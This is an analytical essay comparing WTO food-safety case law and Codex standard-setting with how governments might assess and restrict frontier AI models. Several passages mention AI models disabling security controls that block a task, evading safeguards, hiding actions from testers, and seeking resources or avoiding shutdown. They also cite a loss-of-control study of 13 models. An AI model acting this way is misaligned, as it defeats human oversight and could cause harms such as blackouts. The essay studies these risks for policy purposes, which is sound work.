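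The disagreement over oestradiol shows how much depends on the question a panel asks. The EU's scientists believed that the hormone damages DNA and that they therefore could not identify a safe dose. The Americans and Canadians believed that a safe dose exists and that residues in meat fall below it. One of the panel's experts, Dr Cogliano, said that the evidence demonstrated neither position and that each side was making an assumption. Three others agreed that the residues posed no appreciable risk of cancer. A panel looking for the best science would probably side with those three. Under the 2008 test, the EU's assumption can survive if respectable research supports it, even if most experts would have chosen the other side's.

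The 1998 ruling had let each member choose its level of protection, and the 2008 ruling also gave members more control over the evidence threshold. The later ruling partly answers the complaint, reported by Du, that the scientific requirement leaves governments little real freedom. But the judges did not accept total deference, and they still required risk assessments to be specific. They cited an earlier case about apples, in which the Appellate Body had said that "risk of cancer" has no meaning in the abstract, whereas the risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes does. The EU had to evaluate whether oestradiol residues in treated meat could cause harm, but it did not have to test the hormone on people or separate the effect of the meat from that of other sources.

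The judges also criticised the panel for ignoring new evidence on misuse from the EU's committee, which had reported that misplaced implants and wrong doses could raise hormone levels in meat between twofold and several hundredfold. The judges did not rule on whether the permanent ban was lawful, because the panel's findings were too flawed and the facts too contested. The parties later settled the dispute with a deal on beef quotas, so nobody knows whether the EU's better evidence would have been enough to justify the ban.

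### A risk assessment for one AI model

No tribunal has applied the hormones test to AI, and whether trade law covers AI models is a separate question. Governments could still write the same arrangement into an AI agreement, with a common standard that any country may exceed if it has a risk assessment. The hormones rulings suggest what that assessment would have to contain.

The common standard might let companies release a frontier model as an agent, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, once it has passed agreed tests. A country that wanted to stop a particular model from running unsupervised in its power companies would have to assess that model with the tools and permissions it would have there, since a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a control room. The assessment would also have to name the harm, such as a blackout after the model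 disables a security control that is blocking its task.

To connect the two, the assessors would need evidence that the model tries to get round controls, that it can succeed, and that staff would probably not notice in time. They would need to know how many companies would use it this way. They could include misuse, such as operators switching off safeguards to save time, just as the EU could have included misuse by careless farmers. They would also have to explain why a milder rule, such as requiring human approval for certain actions, would not achieve the country's level of protection.

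Current methods can supply only some of this. Developers mostly run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests do not directly measure the risk the model poses, and that developers have little guidance on how to estimate that risk from the results. Results can also change with small differences in the wording of a prompt, and testers may give a model weaker tools than its users will. Like the cancer monographs, a capability evaluation establishes a hazard.

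Developers also write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, groups current practice into capability evaluations, safety cases and scattered quantitative studies. It finds that these methods miss the causal structure of the risks. Researchers often develop disaster scenarios separately from statistical estimates, so the estimates don't correspond to the scenarios.

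Cyberattacks are the most promising exception. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into a sequence of steps, estimates how often attackers succeed without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much AI helps at each step. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms in one country and that 2 percent succeed. If an AI model's help raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, successful attacks rise from 20 to 45. If each successful attack costs $200,000, the model adds $5 million a year in losses. Every figure can be disputed, but the calculation connects a particular model to a particular harm, which the EU failed to do for beef in 1998.

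Loss of control is harder to assess because it has no such record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that these scenarios may involve systems that deliberately evade safeguards, so a model that passes a test may still be dangerous.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) is an attempt to fill the gap. Researchers tested 13 frontier models on simulated long tasks in contained environments. They scored several factors for each model and multiplied the scores, so one very low factor keeps the total low. For example, a model that scored 0.9 for ability and 0.8 for conflicting goals but only 0.1 for weakness of control would get about 0.07. The study found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 had comparatively low failure rates and Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control.

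This is much closer to a specific assessment than a capability test is, because it distinguishes between models with similar abilities. But the score measures how near a model is to the conditions for losing control, and the failures happened in simulations. There was a similar gap in the hormones dispute, where Canada argued that a hormone that damages DNA in a laboratory dish may not do so in a living animal. In 2008 the judges decided that the EU needed respectable research and coherent reasoning, but did not have to prove Canada wrong. By the same standard, a regulator could probably use the simulations to support restrictions on a model that did badly in them, if the researchers' methods met the standards of their field and the regulator could explain how the simulated failures relate to the use it wanted to restrict.

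### General arguments about misaligned AI

Many people worry about loss of control for more general reasons. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument is that training can produce such goals without anyone noticing, that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and that a sufficiently capable system could do both despite human resistance. This argument applies to advanced AI in general, regardless of the details of any one model.

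This argument would probably fail as the only support for restricting a particular model, for the same reason as the cancer monographs. The EU lost on the hormone MGA even though the judges had almost no evidence that it was safe, because the EU had shown only that MGA belonged to a suspicious family. The lack of studies showing that frontier models are safe therefore would not save the argument, although such studies of the other hormones were part of why the EU lost. To rely on what other AI systems have done, a regulator would need to show how closely the new model resembles them, perhaps because the developer trained it in the same way.

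Arguments from ignorance would do no better. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A supporter of strong precaution would consider that reason enough to keep a model off the market. Under the hormones rulings, however, the possibility of unknown risks looks like theoretical uncertainty, which does not justify a ban. SPS members may require companies to apply for approval and submit data before selling a food additive, which puts much of the work on the producer. But to refuse approval permanently, they need an assessment that shows a risk.

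General arguments still have two legitimate uses. Researchers can use them to decide what to test for, and the 2008 judges accepted that a country with a higher level of protection may need different research from that behind the international standard. A country can also use them to explain how a test result, such as a model hiding its actions from testers, could lead to harm outside the laboratory. Without a test result, there is no evidence connecting the argument to the model.

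A specific risk assessment is harder to produce for AI than for hormones because AI models change quickly. Oestradiol is the same molecule it was in 1981, so the EU could spend years on studies without their going out of date. By the time the loss-of-control study appeared, OpenAI and Google had both moved on from the models it compared. An SPS measure also protects people inside the country that adopts it, as a ban on hormone-treated beef does by keeping the beef away from them, but a ban on a foreign model does not protect a country if the model escapes control in its developer's laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, under rules that outsiders know little about. A right to stricter national rules would therefore help more with risks that arrive with a product, such as faulty AI agents in power companies, than with the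 catastrophes that worry people most.

### Harms that are hard to measure

Critics can object that this test favours harms that scientists can measure. The treaty does not require numbers, but laboratories are good at producing the kind of evidence that satisfied the judges, and other harms leave different evidence. Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to estimate clearly, even in qualitative terms. Manipulation and loss of public trust occur through millions of small events, with no single path from cause to injury. A government that cared most about these harms could lose to one that cared about toxins, regardless of the merits of its concerns.

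The SPS Agreement also covers only threats to life and health. Europeans' anxiety about the quality of their meat helped persuade the judges that the ban was sincere, but it could not justify the ban under Article 5.1. An AI agreement with the same limits would leave out much of what the EU and China regulate.

In *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement*, Denise Prévost, a trade lawyer at Maastricht University, defends the scientific requirement as part of the rule of law, along with the duties of transparency and non-discrimination. She argues that it guards against arbitrary rules and protectionism disguised as health policy. The argument is strong because strict import rules affect foreign producers, who have no vote in the country that makes them. Requiring that country to give reasons outsiders can check is one of the few protections these producers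 have.

Defenders can add that the test is looser than its critics suggest. The 1998 judges rejected a minimum size of risk and accepted factors that can't be measured in a laboratory, and the 2008 judges confirmed that an assessment can be qualitative. AI regulators already accept qualitative assessments. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a developer may rate a systemic risk as "moderate" or "critical" without giving a probability. There are good reasons not to insist on numbers, since Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

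On the narrow question of measurement, discrimination seems to be the wrong example for the critics to use. A researcher can send a hiring model thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often it rejects one and accepts the other, which gives specific evidence about one system and one harm. Nobody can estimate objectively how much the injury matters, but the SPS bargain leaves that judgement to each government. With loss of control, people broadly agree that it would be terrible but disagree about whether any particular model could cause it. If an AI agreement listed discrimination among the harms that count, the specificity requirement would probably be easier to meet for a regulator worried about biased hiring than for one worried about catastrophe.

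The critics have a stronger case that many countries cannot afford the evidence. The EU could pay for 17 studies after it lost, but most countries could not, and a survey by Qiao and colleagues found that governments were often weak at technical evaluation. Countries may also be unable to get the data. The EU lost on MGA while the countries complaining about its ban withheld the safety studies, and the judges found that the panel had no duty to ask for them. With frontier AI, the developer holds most of the evidence, and the American test of hacking ability is classified. Article 5.8 entitles an exporting country to the reasons for a strict rule, but does not require that country to hand over evidence that its product is safe. An AI agreement that copied the SPS agreement without adding this requirement would let a country withhold its test results and then challenge other countries' rules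 for lack of evidence.

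## Acting before the evidence is sufficient

Governments sometimes have to decide about a food or a plant before anyone can assess its risks properly. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets them restrict it in the meantime, provided they also try to find out more. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, a 1999 ruling on fruit imports, the WTO Appellate Body divided the article into four conditions:

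1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information available, which can include other countries' measures.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government that fails to meet any one of Article 5.7's conditions loses its protection and must defend its rule with a risk assessment. It cannot rely on the precautionary principle instead, because the judges held that the principle does not excuse a breach of the treaty. In an emergency, a government can act at once but must notify other members immediately, according to a WTO guide reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues' casebook *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (2025).

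Japan lost the 1999 case on the duties to seek information and to review its measure. It feared the codling moth, whose larvae damage fruit, and required exporters, including American apple growers, to show separately for each variety that their fumigation worked. Japan had collected data, but none on whether the variety affects the treatment. The judges said that a government must seek relevant information but need not succeed in finding it. They set no deadline for the review, since a reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to get and on the kind of measure. In this case the tests would have been relatively easy, so four years was too long.

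Dr Ducom, one of the panel's experts, thought the American position, that one treatment would suit all varieties including future ones, was no more scientific than Japan's. He regretted that nobody had run a research programme to find out. Japan's suspicion might have been correct, but Japan had done too little to check it.

### Insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty

Japan invoked Article 5.7 again in a dispute over fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It allowed in American apples only under strict conditions, such as a disease-free buffer zone around each orchard. Japan argued that the article should cover "unresolved uncertainty", meaning questions that remain open after a great deal of research. In *Japan – Apples* (2003) the WTO Appellate Body disagreed, holding that Article 5.7 applies when the evidence does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether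 in numbers or in words. Scientists and growers had two centuries of experience with fire blight, and the panel's experts were increasingly confident that apples posed a negligible risk of spreading it, so Japan could have assessed the risk despite any remaining doubts.

If twenty sound studies put a lifetime cancer risk somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, a regulator can assess the risk and choose a rule despite the uncertainty. But if the studies contradict one another because nobody has a reliable way to measure exposure, the regulator cannot assess the risk. The judges accepted that Article 5.7 covers this second case, because a large amount of research can still fail to produce reliable evidence.

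Evidence once considered sufficient can also become insufficient. The EU's provisional ban on five hormones raised this issue because Codex had already judged most of them safe. A WTO panel ruled that only a "critical mass" of new evidence could reopen a question on which international standards existed. In 2008 the Appellate Body rejected that test as too rigid. It held that a government may act provisionally if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on earlier conclusions, even if it does not overturn the established science.

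Prévost (2005) argues that the apples ruling, like earlier ones, confined precaution almost entirely to Article 5.7, whose conditions she considers "rigorous, yet realistic". The next big case tested her judgement on an issue where much of the European public had already made up its mind.

### Europe's freeze on genetically modified crops

In June 1999, without passing a law, the EU stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops. A group of five member states, sometimes helped by the Commission's inaction, kept applications from reaching a final decision. Separately, six member states used a "safeguard" clause in European law to ban particular crops that the EU had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and a WTO panel reported in September 2006.

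The EU denied that there had been a freeze, but the panel found that there had been one and that it was still in force in August 2003. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the panel treated the freeze as a procedural decision to postpone approvals, so the requirement for a risk assessment did not apply. The panel found instead that the EU had broken a rule against "undue delay" in approval procedures for 24 of the 27 products examined.

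The panel therefore never decided whether GM crops were safe, or whether Europe's approval law was too strict. Sungjoon Cho, a trade lawyer, thinks it could have treated the freeze as part of that law, which would have obliged it to consider the science. In *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* (American Society of International Law, 2006), he suggests that the panel avoided a burdensome task.

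The EU argued that Article 5.7 protected the national bans, but its own scientific committees had already assessed the same crops. The evidence was therefore sufficient to assess the risk, and Article 5.7 did not apply, even though the member states disagreed with the committees. The member states then needed risk assessments of their own to support their bans, and the panel found that none had one that met the treaty's definition. Under an AI agreement with a common scientific body, a dissenting government would likewise be unable to claim that the evidence was insufficient once that body had assessed a model, unless the government had new and respectable research of its own.

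### What Europe did afterwards

The EU had begun approving GM products again in 2004, so the ruling on the freeze changed little. The national bans were harder to remove. Austria had prohibited two maize varieties, MON 810 and T25, since June 1999. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reported in *EFSA* (2008) that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's risk assessor, had again found no new evidence to justify the ban. The Commission proposed that Austria lift its ban on growing the crops, but other governments rejected the proposal in 2009. According to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*, EFSA reached the same conclusion about other countries' bans, and the Commission let those bans continue.

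In January 2008, the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later it agreed to suspend the request. The US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the dispute as pending.

The European Union eventually separated the question of whether GM crops are safe from the question of whether to grow them. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015), a member state can prohibit the cultivation of an approved GM crop on grounds such as land use, farming policy, socioeconomic effects or cultural traditions, but it may not dispute the EU's safety assessment. Any environmental reasons it gives, such as preserving a particular landscape, must be distinct from those EFSA has assessed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) records that nineteen member states used a transitional window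 in 2015 to exclude all or part of their territory from the cultivation of MON 810.

The directive covers only planting, so GM soybeans and maize can still be traded throughout the EU as food and animal feed. This limits the directive's effect on trade and is much of the reason the compromise has held. Governments that wanted to keep a product out still had to produce evidence of danger. When Austria tried to extend its ban on a GM oilseed rape in food and feed in 2016, EFSA again rejected its data (FeedNavigator, *EFSA dismisses Austrian data on GM trait, calls for wider EU debate*, 2016).

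In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 GM law covered plants from newer techniques, which can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA. A regulation adopted on 17 June 2026 relaxes that position and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the regulation's two categories. Plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most GM rules, unless the changes make them tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. The rest will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states may still ban their cultivation.

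### Letting the importer decide

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000 under the UN's biodiversity convention, gives importing countries more freedom than Article 5.7 does. The first shipment of a living modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed, requires notice to the importing country and its consent. Article 10.6 of the protocol allows the country to refuse the shipment even if there is too little information to be certain about the potential harm.

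Under the protocol, the importer has no duty to commission research, whereas Article 5.7 requires a government that acts as a precaution to seek the evidence itself. The importer can require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it, which suits a country that cannot afford much research. The importer has to reconsider its decision only if the exporter points to new information or changed circumstances, and then has 90 days to respond.

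The EU relied on the protocol in the GM dispute, but the panel declined to apply it because none of the three complaining countries, all large exporters of GM crops, had joined. Brazil, another large grower, did join, so exporters do not always stay out of such treaties. But an AI agreement on this model would depend heavily on the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, and the US government has ruled out compulsory permits at home.

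### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts wrote for some 30 governments, called the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. But AI abilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The experts suggested reducing the dilemma with early-warning systems and with rules agreed in advance that take effect when particular evidence appears.

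*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a demand for proof can distort policy. Evidence about AI accumulates unevenly because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are difficult to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record. The paper compares calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's arguments in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry's in the 1980s, when companies used gaps in the science to postpone regulation. Most of the 15 regulatory goals it proposes would produce information. Governments would register models, require incident reports, give outside assessors access and protect whistleblowers.

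In their historical examples, the warnings proved right, so the examples do not show how often warnings are wrong. In 2013, European Environment Agency researchers examined 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four as cases where regulators had acted on a danger that turned out not to exist. Their strict definition excluded unsettled risks and risks that nobody had regulated. The finding suggests that regulators have seldom restricted something harmless, but it is less informative about what would happen if they acted on weaker evidence than they used in the past.

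By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that society will absorb AI gradually, as it did electricity, and will have time to correct mistakes. They see no sound basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe. They also argue that restricting access to powerful models would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if the restriction failed. They prefer defences that are useful however AI develops, such as better software security. Others want rules based on harm that has already happened. India's guidelines lean that way, and California's governor asked for a firmer empirical basis when he vetoed the stricter frontier AI bill in 2024.

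Mythos weakens the claim that there will be time to adjust, at least for hacking, because the US government changed course only after the ability existed. But the episode also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences, because Anthropic responded by giving selected organisations a head start in repairing their software.

The two camps disagree less about gathering information than about restricting models. Suppose a government estimates that a possible disaster would do $100 billion in damage. A duty to report incidents that costs $50 million is worthwhile if the probability of the disaster exceeds 0.05 percent, assuming the duty would prevent it. On the same assumption, holding back a model at a cost of $5 billion is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 5 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 1 percent should therefore support the reports and oppose the delay.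 Several of the measures Casper and his co-authors propose pass this test even for people who think a disaster very unlikely.

Article 5.7 goes further than Casper and colleagues' information duties because it also permits the restriction, but the government that imposes it must pay for research. No one can yet turn capability tests into reliable estimates of catastrophic risk, so the evidence would often be insufficient in the *Japan – Apples* sense. A regulator could then use general arguments about misaligned AI, along with test results for the model in question, as part of the pertinent information for a temporary rule. Those arguments would not have this legal role in a risk assessment.

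### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic has already acted in roughly this way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who are trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it needs safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, but said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model and could no longer do so. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, and filters that block dangerous answers about weapons.

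The evidence was insufficient because Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 gave people enough help with biological weapons to matter. In one experiment, small groups had two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, but a written plan is far from a working weapon. People using a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42 percent, and Anthropic was satisfied that this model did not need ASL-3. Anthropic could therefore use the same method to reach a conclusion about Sonnet 4 but not about Opus 4. It used the pertinent information it had, including tests by weapons specialists, so it met the first two conditions fairly easily.

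Anthropic also met the duty to seek more information, at least in part. When it announced the safeguards, it promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove them if the model proved to be below the threshold. In February 2026, when it published a new version of its policy, it reported that it had supported a long laboratory trial with ambiguous results. It added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

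A trial by Hong and colleagues, published the same month, shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. In the summer of 2025, they had 153 beginners attempt laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) and five in the internet group (about 7 percent) completed the core tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI models might have hindered the beginners or more than doubled their chances.

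The review is the hardest part to judge. Anthropic did not announce that Opus 4 had fallen below the threshold, and within three months it released a successor, Opus 4.1, also under ASL-3. It kept applying ASL-3 to its larger models but released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 under the lower standard in October 2025. Anthropic therefore did reconsider the question with each release, and sometimes decided that a model needed less protection, but it never settled the original question about Opus 4, which had stopped mattering commercially.

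Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce these conditions. If Japan fails to review a rule on apples, the United States can take it to the WTO, but a biologist has no equivalent recourse when Anthropic's filters block a legitimate question. Anthropic can also change the conditions itself. Its February 2026 policy set a fixed schedule for reviews by introducing public risk reports every three to six months, but it also dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little if its competitors continued.

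Precaution can also spread from one company to another. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its strongest biological safeguards to a new agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement lets governments treat other countries' measures as pertinent information when they adopt their own. This is sensible when those countries have studied the problem, but governments could end up citing one another's precautions with little research behind any of them.

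### Reviews that arrive too late

Suppose a regulator allows only licensed laboratories to use a new model for biology, and commissions a ten-month trial to find out whether the restriction is necessary. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the provisional restriction will have lasted for the model's whole time on the market, and the trial's results will be about a product that is no longer sold. Under the 1999 ruling on fruit, difficult research would justify a long review period, but a long period makes little sense for a product that is replaced so quickly.

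The regulator could tie the rule to an ability, such as helping a beginner to grow a virus, and use evidence about one model when judging its successors. This works much better for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. If a model can help people make weapons, its successor probably can too, but the regulator can infer little about the next model from a harmless one. The regulator would therefore tend to tighten the rules at each review, but could loosen them if researchers found that the assumed route to disaster was unrealistic, or if defences such as vaccines and screening of DNA orders improved.

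AI regulators have one advantage over crop regulators. Austria's ban on GM maize prevented anyone from learning how the crop affected Austrian fields at scale. An AI developer can remove a model's filters and test it in a secure setting while keeping them on in the public version. But the regulator would still depend on the developer to share the results.

Several provisional measures in the food and crop disputes lasted. Austria's maize bans survived repeated rejection by EFSA until the 2015 opt-out made scientific reasons unnecessary. The EU's provisional ban on the five hormones remained after the dispute ended. Orellana (2009), in *Evolving WTO Law Concerning Health, Safety and Environmental Measures*, observes that the EU accepted American and Canadian sanctions rather than drop its hormone ban. But a sample of WTO disputes exaggerates the problem, because governments rarely litigate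 over measures that are about to be withdrawn. Europe's freeze on GM approvals did end, and its rules on newer techniques are becoming looser. These cases show that a duty to review cannot force a government to abandon a popular ban, but they don't show that provisional rules usually become permanent.

An AI agreement could make provisional rules expire on a set date unless the government renewed them with new evidence. Article 5.7 sets no such date. An expiry date alone would reward developers who withheld test results until the rule ran out, so the agreement would also need to pause the countdown whenever a developer refused a reasonable request for data and resume it once the data arrived.

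## International reference standards and the votes that set them

In 1995, Codex voted 33 to 29 to approve five of the six hormones covered by the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, which made the ban easier to attack. A Codex limit is a reference standard, an international text that is not binding but gives legal advantages to countries that follow it. Those advantages have given countries a reason to contest Codex votes.

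### How Codex makes a standard

Lin (2013), in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*, sets out the eight steps of the procedure:

1. A government or committee proposes a standard, and the Commission decides whether to start work.
2. Experts assess the risk and recommend limits, which become a draft.
3. The secretariat sends the draft to governments, industry and other groups for comment.
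4. A specialist committee of government delegates considers the comments and amends the draft.
5. The Commission adopts it provisionally.
6. Governments and others comment again.
7. The committee revises the text again.
8. The Commission adopts the final standard, drops it or suspends it.

For drugs given to farm animals, the experts at Step 2 belong to JECFA, a committee that FAO and the WHO run jointly.

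Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules, each member has one vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast can adopt a standard. The EU may cast as many votes as it has member states present. But delegates have traditionally preferred to talk until nobody objects. Lin explains that this was easy while the standards were entirely voluntary, because a government that disliked a draft could let it pass and announce that it would not follow it. Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, compares the early Codex to an "honourable Club" of senior food safety officials.

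Under the WTO's SPS Agreement, national rules that conform to Codex standards have been presumed lawful since 1995. WTO judges have declined to examine how Codex adopts its standards, so one that passed by two votes has the same legal force as one that passed unanimously. The agreement therefore gave delegates a new reason to judge each draft by its effect on their exports, and a government that let a standard pass could later have it used against them in a trade dispute.

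### The votes of 1995 and 1997

The first big test came that same year, over the hormone limits. Opponents tried to adjourn the debate and lost by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The Commission then adopted the limits by secret ballot, 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions.

At the same meeting, delegates considered limits for recombinant bovine somatotropin, or rBST, a hormone farmers give cows to increase their milk. This time the motion to adjourn succeeded, by 33 to 31 with 6 abstentions. Two years later the Commission voted 38 to 21, with 13 abstentions, to suspend the question again. The limits had reached Step 8 in 1995 and were still at that step in 2012.

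Many delegates were unhappy with these narrow results, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Concept of "Consensus" and Its Application within Codex* (2008). In 1999 the Commission added a rule that members should vote only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. An outside evaluation in 2002 suggested defining consensus as no formal objection from more than one member, and requiring a two-thirds majority for any vote. Governments agreed on neither idea. India kept asking for a definition, while other delegations feared that a precise one would make compromise harder, so the chair still had to judge when efforts to reach consensus had failed.

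### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow more muscle and less fat. Farmers use it in the last weeks before slaughter, so the animals have no time to clear it from their bodies. JECFA found the evidence inadequate in 1993. In 2004 it proposed residue limits, drawing on a study of the drug's effects on the human heart that the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had sponsored. It confirmed the limits in 2006 and in 2010, after examining new data from China.

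In 1996 the EU banned the use of ractopamine's entire class of drugs as growth promoters. In 2007 its delegates told the Codex committee that they could not support the limits because EU law did not allow this use. They later added a scientific objection. *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that EFSA, the EU's risk assessor, reviewed JECFA's work and concluded that the data were insufficient to set a safe daily intake. JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had examined no new data and that studies in monkeys supported the human study.

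*EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* argues that the EU went looking for a scientific objection after its legal one had failed. The paper comes from the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the US government in Taipei. Its argument is plausible, but EFSA's criticism could still have been right. China had a more specific concern, that the draft set no limit for residues in lung.

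The chair tried to broker a compromise through a small group that included the United States, the EU, China and Brazil, but failed. In 2011 the Commission decided by 68 votes to 59, with 9 abstentions, not to vote on the limits. China argued that it and the EU accounted for 70 percent of the world's pork production, and that a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. Supporters of the limits replied that JECFA had assessed the drug three times, and that refusing to act on its advice would undermine the whole system.

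In July 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits on residues of a veterinary growth-promoting drug. Ghana asked for a vote and the EU for a secret ballot. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the Commission agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41 and to proceed to a vote on adoption by 68 to 64. It then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions. If one delegation had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied at 68 to 68, short of a majority. The limit for muscle is 10 micrograms per kilogram, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

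The EU and eight other members recorded reservations. In its *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU argued that a standard meant for everyone needs to be accepted by everyone. The American delegation welcomed the result but agreed that votes should be rare.

### Other legitimate factors

Part of the argument was about which reasons could justify a standard. In 1995 the Commission adopted Statements of Principle on the role of science in its decisions, under which Codex bases its standards on scientific evidence but also considers, where appropriate, "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. If members agree on the level of health protection needed but differ on other considerations, those who object may "abstain from acceptance" without necessarily preventing the decision. Criteria added in 2001 limit the other factors to those that governments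 can accept worldwide, or regionally for regional standards, which excludes most of the considerations they disagree on.

Opponents of rBST cited the health and welfare of cows and the danger that its use would encourage antibiotic resistance. The United States answered that these issues lay outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety question remained. Several governments also pointed out that many countries base their laws on Codex limits, so blocking a limit for reasons only some members share leaves the others without a standard.

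The EU also had a strong case. A limit based only on residues in meat may be right about residues, but it then becomes evidence in trade law against countries whose citizens object to the drug for other reasons. A country cannot avoid this disadvantage by declining to accept the standard, since the standard exists either way.

Zilpaterol, another growth promoter, was a clearer test of the principles. In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess it, because the EU intended to block any limits. The assessment went ahead on the advice of FAO's lawyers. By 2023 the chair had consulted about 90 members and found no further objections to the science (USDA, *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session*, 2023), but the members still could not agree on limits.

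Britain proposed a footnote saying that members could invoke the Statements of Principle and abstain from acceptance. China and Thailand were interested, but the United States said the footnote would devalue the standard. The EU offered to let the limits advance to Step 8 if they stayed there. The Commission rejected both ideas and adopted the limits by 88 to 49, with 11 abstentions.

The two-thirds rule that the 2002 evaluation proposed would have stopped all four of the standards below:

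| Standard | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 53% |
| Natural mineral waters, 1997 | 33 | 31 | 52% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 64% |

Such a rule would have protected the minority, but it would also have let a third of the members block a limit whose scientific basis nobody contested.

### What the ractopamine vote changed

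The largest opponents did not change their rules after the vote. The EU said at once that it would keep its ban, and others said the same. China also kept its ban, and in a January 2020 trade agreement with the United States it promised only to assess the drug's risks in consultation with American experts.

Taiwan, which is not a member of Codex, did change its rules. Within three weeks of the vote, its legislature decided to allow ractopamine residues in beef, and its regulators then adopted the Codex limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram. But the United States had been pressing Taiwan for years to admit American meat, and Taiwan's government had announced the policy in March, before the vote. The standard probably made an unpopular decision easier to defend but did not cause it.

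When the Commission adopted the limits, Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* predicted that they would help exporters challenge bans in countries such as China. In the following decade no exporter took one of these bans to a WTO panel. This may be because the United States and Canada had won the hormones dispute and the EU had still kept its ban. The ractopamine standard was most useful to governments that already wanted to admit the meat. In 2011 the American delegation had similarly said that no government would have to permit the drug.

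### Which trade rules could reach AI

The SPS Agreement covers measures against pests and diseases, and against additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food and animal feed, so it does not apply to AI models. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) is more likely to apply, because it covers technical rules for goods in general, including rules on safety, quality and labelling.

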